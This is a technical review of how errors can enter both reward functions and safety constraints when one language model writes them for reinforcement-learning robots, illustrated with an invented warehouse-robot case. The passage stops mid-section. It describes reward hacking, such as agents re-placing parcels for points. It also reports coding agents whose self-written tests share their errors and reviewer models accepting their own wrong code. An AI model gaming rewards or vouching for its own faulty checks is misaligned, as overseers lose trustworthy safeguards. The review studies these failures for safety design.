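# Common-mode failure when one language model writes both the task reward and the safety constraints

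## Rewards, constraints and what independent protection means

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. A reward function, which is code or a formula, scores the agent's behaviour, and training changes the agent to raise that score. Where the agent could hurt someone, engineers often add constraints, which are rules its behaviour must satisfy whatever reward breaking them would bring. Constraints partly insure against a wrong reward function. Language models can now write reward functions from a plain description of a task, as *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) describes, and *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys control systems in which such models adjust the constraints too. When one model writes both, a single mistake can make both the reward function and the constraints wrong. Engineers call the failure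 of two or more safeguards from one shared cause a common-mode failure.

### A robot and its reward

Suppose a wheeled robot carries parcels from warehouse shelves to a packing table, across a floor where people work. At each moment it has some information about its state (position, speed, distance to the nearest person) and picks an action, such as turning or speeding up. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on its state. Training starts with a poor policy, runs it many times, usually in simulation, and shifts it toward the actions that brought more reward. Training aims to increase the total reward over a whole run, or episode, so a slow detour can still be the better choice if it ends in a delivery. The robot also has to try unfamiliar actions to learn what they do, and some of them have bad results.

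Suppose the reward function gives a robot 10 points each time a parcel lands on the table. The robot can exploit this by lifting a parcel off the table and putting it back, which earns another 10 points much faster than fetching a new one. Su and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which furniture-assembly robots repeatedly pick up and drop one screw.

Training finds errors like this because it searches for the highest score, and the engineer's intention is not part of the calculation. If the formula scores some behaviour too highly, that behaviour moves up the ranking, and a more thorough search is more likely to reach it. This is usually called reward hacking. Often the result is useless but harmless, such as a robot that moves the same parcel around all day. The error is dangerous when the highest-scoring behaviour also puts someone at risk, for example when a reward for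 deliveries per hour doesn't account for the people on the floor.

### Why safety rules stay outside the reward

An obvious repair is to subtract points whenever the robot comes within a metre of a person. Suppose each delivery earns 10 points, and the robot can either cut through the packing area, which gives 30 deliveries and 20 close passes an hour, or go round it, which gives 24 deliveries and no close passes. With a penalty of 1 point per pass, cutting through earns 280 points and going round earns 240. Going round scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 3, so a penalty of 5 solves the problem for this particular reward. But if a mistake elsewhere in the code counts every delivery twice, cutting through earns 500 points and going round earns 480, so the robot cuts through again even though the penalty hasn't changed. A penalty inside a reward is one term in a sum, so a large enough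 error in another term outweighs it.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) gives two further reasons for keeping safety out of the reward. First, a designer can't work out the right penalty from a safety requirement before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a penalty that eventually produces a safe robot doesn't guarantee safety during training, which matters if the robot trains in a real building. The paper proposes constraints as the standard remedy. A rule of "at most two close passes an hour" excludes the route through the packing area whether that route earns 280 points or 5,000.

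The standard way to write this down is the constrained Markov decision process. Beside the reward function it has a cost function, which is code that marks or measures violations of the constraint; here it adds 1 for each close pass. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $J_R(\pi)$ is the total reward it collects per episode on average, $J_C(\pi)$ is the total cost it runs up per episode on average, and $d$ is a limit that a person chooses.

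Most training algorithms cannot handle a side condition directly, so a common method turns it into a price. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \left[ J_R(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right) \right]$$

The agent trains on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, where $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm compares the average cost with the limit $d$. It raises $\lambda$ if the cost is over the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, if the cost is under. In the warehouse, $\lambda$ climbs past 3 and the robot starts going round. With the double-counted deliveries, $\lambda$ climbs past 6, and no engineer has to notice the mistake. This method still uses a penalty, but the algorithm sets its size based on the violations that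 occur.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that training is unstable because the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other. The formula sets a limit that no reward can outweigh, but an algorithm enforces that limit only approximately.

### Limits on the average and checks on every action

The constrained Markov decision process also limits only the average cost, so single episodes can go far over the limit. If each close pass costs 1, ninety-nine episodes with none and one with a hundred have an average cost of 1. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, trained simulated cars with a standard multiplier algorithm and a cost budget of 25 per episode. In light traffic, 14.0 per cent of test episodes cost more than four times the budget, which is still compatible with an average of 25. In the densest traffic, 31.6 per cent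 did, which is enough to put the average above 31, so the cars exceeded the average limit as well.

A stricter kind of constraint has to hold at every step. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to such constraints because it responds only to totals. One alternative is a shield, which checks each proposed action against a constraint and blocks or replaces any that breaks it. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the idea into reinforcement learning from work on other automatic systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or correct an unsafe choice before it takes effect. The constraint layer consists of the constraints and whatever enforces them, either a multiplier in training or a shield in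 use.

A shield has to look ahead because a robot two metres from a person has broken no rule, but soon will if it is moving too fast to stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains how to compute such dangerous states in advance. The computation works backwards from the forbidden states. It marks every state from which the surroundings could force the robot into a forbidden one, whatever the robot does. Then it marks every state from which they could force the robot into a marked one, and repeats this step until it finds no new states. The shield allows only actions that keep the robot out of the forbidden and marked states.

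In one demonstration, they trained a simulated delivery drone while treating a second drone as if it were trying to ram the first. The reward already subtracted points for collisions, but without a shield the drone learned to avoid them only after colliding many times during training. With a shield, it never collided.

When no exact model of the surroundings is available, a learned filter can serve a similar purpose, but without the formal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues simulated a humanoid robot walking near zones that represented people. A policy with no safety terms stayed out of the zones in 80.37 per cent of runs. A policy trained and run with a filter stayed out in 99.95 per cent and kept 97 per cent of its task reward. A smaller test is closer to the case of a bad reward. A point moved along a line, with the highest rewards outside the permitted stretch, so the reward favoured leaving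 it. The filter kept the point inside from every start where that was possible. When they cut the maximum weight on safety in the filter's training to a quarter, safe runs fell from 100 per cent to 0.01 per cent, so a learned filter can fail for the same reason as a penalty in the reward, because safety is given too little weight.

Könighofer and colleagues describe a shield's specification as independent of the agent's learning objective, meaning that the rule against collisions can be written without mentioning the reward. This is useful, but they note that the guarantee is only as good as the model of the world behind it. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Whether the person or program that got the reward wrong would also get that model wrong is a separate question, and it requires a different sense of "independent".

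### Two pumps on one power supply

Reliability engineers use "independent" in the statistical sense, in which two failures are independent if knowing that one occurred does not change the probability of the other. For example, a cellar might have two pumps, either of which can keep it dry, and each might fail on one day in a hundred. If the pumps fail independently, both are out on one day in ten thousand (1/100 × 1/100). If they instead share a power supply, and power cuts cause half of each pump's failures, each pump is still as reliable as before, but both are out on about one day in two hundred. When one pump has failed, the chance that the other has failed too is then about one half.

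Definitions vary slightly. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary, requires that the parts fail in the same manner and from one cause. *Dependent Failure Analysis*, a chapter of the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems, uses "common cause" for the general case and "common mode" only for parts that fail alike. It lists supply failures as one of two broad causes of dependent failure. According to the chapter, engineers usually find design faults when they first test a system, but dependent failures in software are less likely to show up then.

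Nuclear engineering offers a closer parallel to the robot than the pumps do. *Item C-13* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's catalogue of safety issues began as a concern about identical components failing together. It later expanded to cover plants that use the same sensors for control (running the reactor) and protection (shutting it down). A reward function corresponds to control, and a constraint corresponds to protection. If both depend on one source of information about the world, an error in that source affects both.

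The usual defence against common-mode failure is to make the safeguards different from each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls this diversity, and its glossary lists different design teams as one way to achieve it. Software engineers use N-version programming, in which they run several programs written separately to the same specification and take the majority answer. This helps to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs. Accountants and security engineers use separation of duties, dividing a task so that no single party can both make a decision and approve it. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice may not also release the payment.

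### The conditional miss rate

For the warehouse robot, a correct reward is the first thing that keeps people safe and the constraint is the second. How much protection the constraint adds depends on its conditional miss rate, which is the probability that it fails to stop the harm, given that the reward is wrong. Suppose a language model writes a faulty constraint for one task in twenty. If its errors in constraints are independent of its errors in rewards, the constraint still works in nineteen of every twenty cases where the reward is wrong. If the two kinds of error tend to occur together, the constraint could fail in half or more of those cases, even though the overall rate is still one in twenty.

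The experiments above do not measure this number. Zhang and colleagues defined the forbidden zone themselves, then used that definition both to train the filter and to judge whether a run was safe. Tetteh and Fleming likewise took the simulator's cost function as correct. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms, but it assumes the constraint contains no mistakes. Such work can show that a correct constraint still works when the reward is wrong. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested this with deliberately wrong rewards, and its method avoided reward hacking that would have broken the safety rules.

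Those who regard the constraint as a separate safeguard can build on such results. Ray and colleagues argued for separating "do"s from "don't"s when describing behaviour, partly because the "don't"s carry over between tasks. A cost function that penalises striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. On this view, the constraint is also easier than the reward to get right, for a language model as for a person, because it draws on a short list of familiar prohibitions. A mistake in scoring parcel deliveries need not affect it.

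The opposing position is that the constraint only repeats the judgement already in the reward. Ray and colleagues reported a more general objection, that cost functions can contain errors just as reward functions can, so constraints may only move the problem elsewhere. Part of their answer was that methods for learning rewards from human data can also learn cost functions. This is convenient, but it gives both functions the same source. A single language model that writes both can make the same mistake in each. Suppose a robot's distance sensor reports feet and the model assumes metres. It writes a reward for full speed whenever the reading is above 3, and a constraint that forbids any reading below 1. The robot then runs at full speed just over 90 centimetres from a person without violating the constraint.

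## How language models write rewards and constraints

Language models were used to write rewards before they were used to write constraints. Eureka, a 2023 system, had a model write reward code for simulated robots and gave it no instructions about safety. Later systems asked the model for safety terms in the same code, a separate cost function, or the whole problem with its constraints. These systems differ in the input and feedback they give the model and in who checks the result, which affects how much the reward and the constraint have in common.

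### Eureka searches for a high score

Eureka, as summarised in *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024), gives a language model a plain-language description of the task and the simulator code that defines the robot's state and actions. The model writes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each one and scores every policy using a separate formula for task success. The model then receives the best reward function, its score and a record of how each term changed during training, and writes a new batch. After a set number of rounds, Eureka returns the reward function whose policy scored highest.

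*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses a similar loop with more checks on the code. It runs each new reward function in a sandbox, a closed environment that offers only basic operations, and sends any syntax or run-time errors back to the model for up to three retries. It then does a short training run, and if the success rate is too low, the model gets a diagnosis and revises its code. None of these checks covers safety, so a reward for racing past people would pass them all as long as the robot arrived.

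In Eureka, the task score still comes from outside the language model. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, which removes this outside score. Its model derives performance measures from the task description and uses them to choose among the rewards it wrote. The average candidate failed, so the method needs many runs and relies on the model's own measures to pick out a good one.

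### DrEureka puts safety in the same prompt

In a simulator, a robot can often score higher by overloading its motors or moving unnaturally. Ma and colleagues observed that Eureka's search therefore tends to favour reward functions without safety terms, such as a penalty for high motor torque. They considered adding these terms by hand afterwards, but someone would have to define them, and a term with too much weight could make the robot far too cautious. DrEureka instead adds a safety instruction to the task description, in the same prompt, and lets the language model weigh the task and safety terms together.

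For a four-legged robot, the prompt asks for a speed of exactly 2 metres per second. It also asks for a level torso about 0.34 metres up, smooth leg movements and joints that stay within their limits. The model, GPT-4, answered with a reward that multiplies five factors at each step:

$$R = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5g} \cdot (1-D) \cdot e^{-0.1a}$$

Here $v$ is the forward speed, $h$ is the height of the torso, $g$ measures how far the body tilts, $D$ is 1 if any joint has passed its limit and 0 otherwise, and $a$ measures how much the action changed since the last step. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward for that step by 39 per cent. An action change of size 1 reduces it by only 10 per cent, and a joint past its limit reduces it to zero. The prompt supplied the targets, but the model set these weights.

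Multiplication avoids one weakness of the warehouse penalty. If a mistake doubles the speed factor, the reward for a step with a joint past its limit is still zero. But the robot can exceed the limit if doing so leads to more reward later, so the joint limit is still not a constraint.

The score used to pick the winning reward function does not measure safety. For walking, it measures only how close the robot's speed is to the target, and for a second task, balancing on a yoga ball, it measures the time before a fall. A candidate without safety terms would therefore win if its policy scored better, and only the prompt discourages this. The yoga-ball prompt also gave the model competing instructions, to put safety above performance but to keep the weights on its regularisation terms, such as penalties for jerky movement, small.

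Ma and colleagues tested the walking policies with a real robot on a five-metre track. Eureka's policy failed to walk. A policy trained in the same plain simulator with DrEureka's reward reached 1.21 metres per second, which suggests that the safety instruction made a large difference. In the full method, the language model also chooses how to vary friction, weight and other physical properties during training, so that the policy can work in the real world. The resulting policy averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for one trained with a reward and settings that people had designed.

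These are measures of task performance, and the comparison includes no separate safety score. In two further tests, the language model had to choose the physical ranges with little or no guidance. The reward still contained all its safety terms, but 15 of 16 policies in each test moved in jerky and dangerous ways. Often the motor protection in the robot's controller, which the language model had no part in, cut the power at once.

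*Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) also uses model-written rewards for several goals at once. It reports that agents trained on rewards from a single attempt tend to complete one task and neglect the others. To address this, people set a separate measure for each task, and the model first writes a reward for the most critical or difficult tasks, then adjusts it for the rest. The separate measures let people notice when a safety goal is being neglected, which DrEureka's single score does not.

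### Models that write cost functions

A separate cost function lets training limit safety violations directly. In *E2CFD*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) believed they were the first to have a language model write such a function. The model gets a description of the task, the safety requirement, and the code of the original reward and cost functions. It writes several candidate cost functions, and people add some rough ones. A filter removes code with syntax errors, and then a person rejects candidates that clearly contradict the safety requirement.

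E2CFD then adds each cost function to the reward as a penalty, trains an agent for a while and scores the result. The language model also writes the scoring formula. E2CFD combines the cost functions into a weighted sum, giving higher-scoring ones more weight, and sends the sum back to the language model for another round.

Although the model writes a cost function, the agent trains on a single sum, which has the same weakness as the warehouse penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that such a penalty can fail when the agent misjudges the value of unfamiliar states. E2CFD has no Lagrange multiplier, so it relies on the model and the search to find a large enough penalty.

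Wang and colleagues tested the method on one task in Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated problems, in which a robot heads for a goal among hazardous areas in fixed positions. An ordinary algorithm with no safety measures entered a hazardous area 22 times per hundred episodes, compared with 0 to 3.9 times for versions of E2CFD. The language model wrote the score that guided the search but not this final measure of safety, because the benchmark defines the hazardous areas. Results varied with the formula the model wrote for the score. With full training runs, one formula led to an agent that always reached the goal and never entered a hazardous area, while another led to an agent that reached the goal in 87 per cent of episodes and entered one 1.3 times per hundred episodes.

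*RL2* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a narrower job in managing a local power grid. People define the operating cost that the reward is based on and set the limits on voltage and line load. The model only turns those limits into penalties, then revises the penalties after seeing how the trained agent performs. Its first attempts often failed to prevent unsafe actions. Equipment limits don't depend on the model, because the agent can only choose actions that respect them.

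*Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents PROCO, a system for cases where trial and error is too dangerous. The agent learns from recorded runs, but nearly all of them are safe, so they contain little information about danger. The recordings include the reward. For the safety constraint, people describe the rule and the meaning of each sensor reading in plain language, and a language model writes a function, `get_cost`, that returns 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a safe one.

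The prompt instructs the model to be "a little more conservative" than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe. PROCO learns from the recordings to predict what happens next, and uses these predictions to find states from which a violation is unavoidable. The predictions get worse with every step, so counting more states as unsafe helps because fewer steps are needed to reach one.

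PROCO then tests get_cost on recorded data. The function must flag all of the unsafe states, of which there are up to 100, and should flag between 10 and 30 per cent of the safe ones. If it misses either target, the model gets the result and tries again, up to ten times. In one task, the rule forbade coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The model described its first function as conservative, but the function used exactly 0.3 metres and flagged only 2 per cent of the safe states. The second used 0.6 metres and flagged 40 per cent. The model settled on 0.45 metres in the third.

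A walking robot had a speed limit of 2.3415. The sensor reading contains the speed at the end of each step, but the robot can break the limit during a step and then slow down. A function that applied the written rule with a 5 per cent margin therefore caught only 98 of the 100 unsafe states. A 10 per cent margin caught 99, and the language model then widened it to 15 per cent. The description did not mention this gap, but the recorded violations revealed it. They would probably also reveal a confusion of feet and metres, since the function would then miss many unsafe states.

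Xue and colleagues measured safety independently of the model, using the costs built into Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. They added PROCO to three existing algorithms and trained them without unsafe recordings. The best combination was safe on 15 of 17 tasks, while the same algorithm without PROCO was safe on none. Adding PROCO lowered that algorithm's average cost from 10.70 to 0.60, where anything up to 1 counted as safe, but also lowered its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. With no rounds of feedback, the average cost was 1.45. On one task, removing the instruction to be conservative raised the cost from 0.30 to 3.98.

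These experiments show that a language model can write a useful cost function when people supply the rule and the data to test the function on. In each test, the reward came from a source other than the model, so the experiments don't measure how often the function fails when the reward is wrong.

### Models that write the whole problem

Two systems from 2025 have one model write both the reward and the safety constraints. They turn a plain-language description of the problem into a Markov decision process, which formally specifies the states, the actions, the likely results of each action and the reward.

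Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, have the model write in Prolog, a language for logical rules. The model first writes the starting state and the basic facts. It then writes the actions from a prompt that includes its first answer, and the rewards from a prompt that includes both earlier answers. In their early trials, this gave more accurate and coherent output than a single request. However, an error in the first answer can carry over into the later ones.

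In the third answer, the model sorts the requirements into necessary conditions, which must always hold, and sufficient conditions, which are desirable extras. An action that breaks any necessary condition gets a fixed large negative reward and nothing for the extras. Otherwise, the system adds up the rewards for the extras. Rewards from later actions can still offset the penalty.

A solver then computes the best policy for one of two goals, which the user chooses. The first is to minimise the reward value, which deters violations only if penalties have positive values at this stage. The second is to maximise the probability of reaching a state with a given label, and the language model also writes that label. As Saccon and colleagues describe it, the second goal doesn't use the reward, so a necessary condition affects the policy only if the label or the available actions also reflect it.

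A person checks the Prolog code before use because the system can't detect errors automatically. The published table lists errors by GPT-4o in two of the fifteen test problems, and the text mentions another. The errors were small, such as writing "ball3" for "ball3_position". A newer model, GPT-5-mini, made none. In one group of problems, a vehicle had to cross a factory without hitting workers. But an example in the prompt already listed avoiding workers as necessary and saving time as an extra, so these problems were a weak test of whether the model could tell necessary requirements from extras by itself.

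They also did not measure safety separately. People judged whether the code was correct, and the vehicle's success rate counted crossings without an emergency stop, the same criterion the model used to label success. Four people, two of them from the research team, each built a block structure twice with help from a real robot arm. All of them succeeded, but this tested task completion rather than safety.

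*A-LAMP* (Je-Gal, Yi and Lee, 2025) divides the work more finely. It uses separate prompts to one model, called agents, to extract the known quantities, objective, variables and constraints, in that order. Later agents turn these into formulas, define the states, actions and reward, and write the simulator and training code. The agent that writes the reward receives the list of constraints. On harder tasks, the early agents also rate their confidence in their answers, and when it is low, they recheck the answer or ask a person.

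On five tasks, with twenty trials each, A-LAMP produced a working policy more often than a single request to the same model, GPT-4o. The success rate rose from 10 to 45 per cent for a parcel-delivery drone and from 5 to 30 per cent for stock control. However, none of the success measures directly covers the constraints. A formal model counts as correct if its states, actions and reward are correct, and a policy counts as a success if it collects high reward and meets the goals of the task.

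As a result, runs counted as successes can contain faulty constraints. One task is to balance a pole on a cart that, according to the description, can move left and right. The model wrote a constraint that the cart's velocity must not be negative, which forbids moving left. The reward had no such mistake, and the trained policy balanced the pole well, so training can't have enforced the constraint.

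The drone example is closer to a real safety problem. Each move uses 1 unit of energy and each delivery uses 2, and the drone starts with between 100 and 150 units. One constraint counts only the moves. Another caps total use at 150, even when the drone starts with 100. A drone that starts with 100 units, makes 98 moves and delivers two parcels needs 102 units, yet it satisfies both constraints. A third constraint, that the charge must never fall below zero, catches this case if the simulated battery deducts energy for deliveries. The reward apparently overcounts delivery energy, since it subtracts twice the amount used.

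### How much the reward and the constraint share

Systems like these two are rare. Xue and colleagues call the use of language models to write costs "largely underexplored". *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) lists seven systems with model-written rewards or training tasks, all from 2023 or 2024, and its table has no category for constraints. Recent work more often uses a model for only one part of this process. Tetteh and Fleming, for example, used a model only to score images, as an extra signal alongside the simulator's reward and cost.

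In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the reward comes from the environment. A user writes an instruction, such as "avoid plants and printers", and the language model turns it into a rule that the system checks while the agent acts. RoboGuard and AgentSpec also check behaviour against explicit rules.

Using a second model is still mostly a proposal. Su and colleagues warn that a model can write a plausible reward that encourages dangerous behaviour. They suggest having another model or a formal verifier check the reward, with human approval where safety is critical. Checking a reward this way is different from having a second model write the constraint without seeing the reward.

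The table orders the systems from the most shared to the least. Even in the last group, the model still makes some judgements. E2CFD's model also writes the score that selects its cost functions, and PROCO's model chooses how far to widen the rule.

| What reward and constraint share | System | Source of the reward | Source of the safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One function | Eureka | Model | None |
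| One function | DrEureka, Ma and colleagues | Model | Same model and code, following a human instruction |
| One function | Formation control, *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* | Model | Same model and code |
| One conversation | Prolog generator, Saccon and colleagues | Model | Same model, in the same answer |
| Separate calls to one model | A-LAMP, Je-Gal and colleagues | Model, after seeing the constraints | Same model, in an earlier call |
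| Separate models | No system above; Su and colleagues propose a second model as critic | – | – |
| Human rules that a model translates | E2CFD, Wang and colleagues | Benchmark | Model, from a human requirement |
| Human rules that a model translates | RL2, Yang and colleagues | People | Model, from human limits |
| Human rules that a model translates | PROCO, Xue and colleagues | Recorded data | Model, from a human rule, tested on data |
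| Human rules that a model translates | Run-time rules, Yao and colleagues | Environment | Model, from a user's instruction |

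## How one mistake enters both the reward and the constraint

A model that confuses feet with metres can build the same error into both the reward and the constraint, which will then be consistent with each other. A second invented example shows why checks can miss such an error and how training leads the robot to it.

### A tray robot and one misread variable

Suppose a company asks a language model for a reward function and a constraint for a warehouse robot. The robot must deliver as many trays as possible without touching anyone. The simulator supplies a variable called `human_dist`, the distance in metres to the nearest person, which it measures from the centre of the robot to the centre of the person. The model assumes that the variable holds the gap between their surfaces. It decides that half a metre of clear space is enough and writes this:

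```
# ILLUSTRATION: invented code, not from any real system
# What the model assumes: human_dist = gap between surfaces
# What it really holds:   human_dist = centre to centre

reward(state):
    points = 10 * trays_delivered
    if human_dist < 0.50:
        points = points - 50
    return points

cost(state):        # constraint: total cost must stay at 0
    if human_dist < 0.50:
        return 1
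    return 0
```

Seen from above, the robot and a person are circles with radii of 0.35 and 0.25 metres, so they touch when their centres are 0.60 metres apart. Keeping half a metre of clear space between them would need a threshold of 1.10 metres. The model chose 0.50 metres, at which the two bodies would overlap by 10 centimetres.

The model checks its code before training. At a reading of 0.40, the reward subtracts 50 points and the cost function returns 1. At 0.70, neither function reacts. The model takes that reading to mean 70 centimetres of free space, but the real gap is 10 centimetres. The penalty and the constraint also start at the same distance, which looks like careful work. Every check passes because the expected answers come from the same misreading as the code.

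Two lanes lead to the delivery point. The direct lane passes 0.55 metres from where a packer stands, and a trip takes 20 seconds. The outer lane stays 1.20 metres away, and a trip takes 24 seconds. In an hour, the robot delivers 180 trays and earns 1,800 points in the direct lane, compared with 150 trays and 1,500 points in the outer lane. Neither lane triggers a penalty in the reward or a violation of the constraint, so training settles on the direct lane, where a real robot would hit the packer. If the simulator treats people as solid, the reading never falls below 0.60, so the constraint can't register a violation however hard the robot pushes.

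The usual ways of enforcing a constraint don't help here. The recorded cost is zero, so a Lagrange multiplier does not rise, and a shield would block only moves that lead to a reading below 0.50. Training for speed also leads the robot to pass as close as the faulty threshold allows, because the shortest way round a forbidden circle runs along its edge. A constraint threshold of 1.10 would have sent the robot to the outer lane even with the faulty reward.

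A shared misreading is one of four ways a mistake can enter both the reward and the constraint. The model may also overlook a hazard in both, rely on a specification or simulator that has a gap, or copy an error from one function while writing the other. All four can also happen with two separate authors. But authors who think alike tend to make the same misreadings and oversights, so the two functions are most likely to share these when one model writes both. A gap in the specification affects any author who relies on it, and any author who sees the earlier work can copy its errors.

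### Misreading an instruction or a variable

Real coding agents make errors like the tray robot's. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined programs that agents wrote for finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures deform under load. The agents tested their programs before submitting them. In 71 of the failures the paper classified (28.5 per cent), the program and the calculations used to check it shared an error or an untested assumption. In one task, the model Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter and used the same interpretation in the program and in the expected test results. The program passed the model's own tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

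*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) classifies this as a common-mode failure because code and tests based on one wrong interpretation fail on the same inputs. It adds that two agents running on the same model may share errors even when neither sees the other's work, because they have the same training data. It treats the size of that effect as an open question.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) provides some evidence on the effect of a shared author. Ten models reviewed finished code for requests based on the histories of real Python projects, without being told who had written it. Each model had also written some of the code, with 109 wrong programs, each paired with a correct program by the same model for the same request.

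The three OpenAI reviewers accepted 68 to 82 per cent of their own wrong programs, but 37 to 52 per cent of other models' wrong programs. They also rejected fewer of their own correct programs (14 to 34 per cent) than of other models' correct programs (45 to 61 per cent). They therefore tended to accept their own work whether or not it was right, as one would expect if a model interprets a request the same way each time.

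The pattern was weaker elsewhere. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91 per cent of its own wrong programs and 75 per cent of other models' wrong programs. Four of the ten models showed no clear difference. The reviewers outside the OpenAI group accepted most wrong code regardless of which model wrote it, so a preference for their own code could make less difference to their acceptance rates.

Running tests did little to reveal these mistakes. The agents ran tests before 97 per cent of their submissions. Of all submissions, 8.6 per cent failed the hidden tests for the request, compared with 8.3 per cent of those that followed a passing test run.

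The closest evidence on rewards comes from *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, which audited 49 revised, model-written reward functions and labelled the main fault in each. In 23 of them, the fault was reward flooding, in which small bonuses at every step outweigh the reward for finishing the task. One function gave 0.02 points for each step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. Another 17 got the environment or its programming interface wrong, for example by confusing the numbers that stand for different actions or by using data fields that didn't exist. The other 9 were rare or mixed cases.

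Of these two common faults, reward flooding need not affect a constraint, because a cost function has no bonus to inflate. The other fault, a wrong idea of what a variable contains, can affect every function that uses the variable. The audit did not include constraints, so it can't show how many of the 17 misunderstandings would have recurred in one. Its figure of 17 in 49 is also not the rate for model-written rewards in general, because the sample came from functions already under repair. The labels are uncertain too, since a second model that labelled the same functions matched the authors' labels on 35 of the 49.

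A result in the same work weakly suggests that asking the model again doesn't remove such faults. In a puzzle where the agent has to find a key and open a door, the agent succeeded in 60.1 per cent of episodes when the model wrote three rewards separately and the best was kept, compared with 86.7 per cent when the model revised one reward using feedback from training. The proposed explanation is that separately written rewards often share systematic flaws. But each method had only ten runs, so the difference could be due to chance.

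A different model might also have misread `human_dist`, because the name suggests the wrong meaning to anyone who doesn't look up how the simulator measures it. Using a second model helps to the extent that it misreads different things from the first.

### A hazard the model never considered

Now suppose the tray robot's model has read every variable correctly, but the trays hold hot soup. If the robot brakes hard near someone, a tray can slide off and scald them with soup. The reward has no term for braking, and the constraint forbids only contact between the robot and a person, so the spill doesn't violate it. Every line of the code is correct, but both functions lack a line that would have prevented the accident.

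Tests written by coding agents have similar omissions. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents software projects to extend in stages. In 239 stages, an agent's code passed the agent's own tests, which covered every criterion in the specification, but failed the hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4 per cent of these failures, and a missed case or a partial implementation caused another 24.3 per cent. Tests that covered every criterion could therefore still miss cases within a criterion.

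*Who Verifies the Builder?* gives a reason to expect this: whoever builds a program also decides what to test, and is likely to leave the same things out of both the program and the tests. Much the same applies to an author who writes a reward and is then asked to list the dangers.

A second attempt by the same model is more likely to find the missing hazard if the model's oversights vary between attempts. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that bugs in model-written programs were tightly clustered and less varied than those in programs written by people. Tests built mainly from model-written material missed many of the human bugs. If safety oversights follow the same pattern, asking one model twice for a list of hazards will tend to produce the same omissions. This is an inference from programming errors, though, and a model asked specifically about dangers may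 do better than one asked to test its own code.

### A gap in the specification or simulator

Some mistakes are already in the material given to whoever writes the reward and the constraints. Suppose the warehouse simulator contains only people who stand upright with their arms at their sides. The radius of 0.25 metres fits them but is too small for a packer who leans across the lane. A second model or an experienced engineer would make the same error if they relied on the simulator.

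The misreading of `human_dist` could itself come from incomplete documentation. The model made an avoidable mistake if the documentation states that the distance runs from centre to centre, but every author has to guess if it only says "distance to nearest person". This kind of omission occurred with PROCO's walking robot, where the description of the speed limit left out the sensor's blind spot within a step. N-version programming has the same problem, since separate teams may work from one ambiguous specification.

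*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes the problems such gaps can cause. Agents recreated established command-line programs without access to the original code, including `make`, which manages the steps for building other software. The agents wrote the new version of `make` and many of its tests from the same specification. When the researchers used it to build real software, they found several missing or incomplete features that the tests had not caught, and repairs took about another week. Some of these may have been the agents' oversights rather than gaps in the specification. But a person could settle some ambiguities only by running the original program, because neither the documentation nor the existing tests resolved them.

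Extra information can mislead every author too. In the key-finding puzzle, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* compared rewards written with and without text descriptions of game events. The success rate was 55.2 per cent with the descriptions and 86.8 per cent when they were removed from both the prompt and the game. Some descriptions reported progress with irrelevant objects, which apparently led the model to reward the wrong things. Each version had only five runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A constraint based on the same descriptions could also have gone wrong, no matter who wrote it.

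### Copying from the first function to the second

An author who has seen the reward may take its assumptions for granted when writing the constraint. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect with programs and tests in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They used GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on three sets of Python problems. HumanEval+ and MBPP contain mostly short exercises, and BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use existing software libraries.

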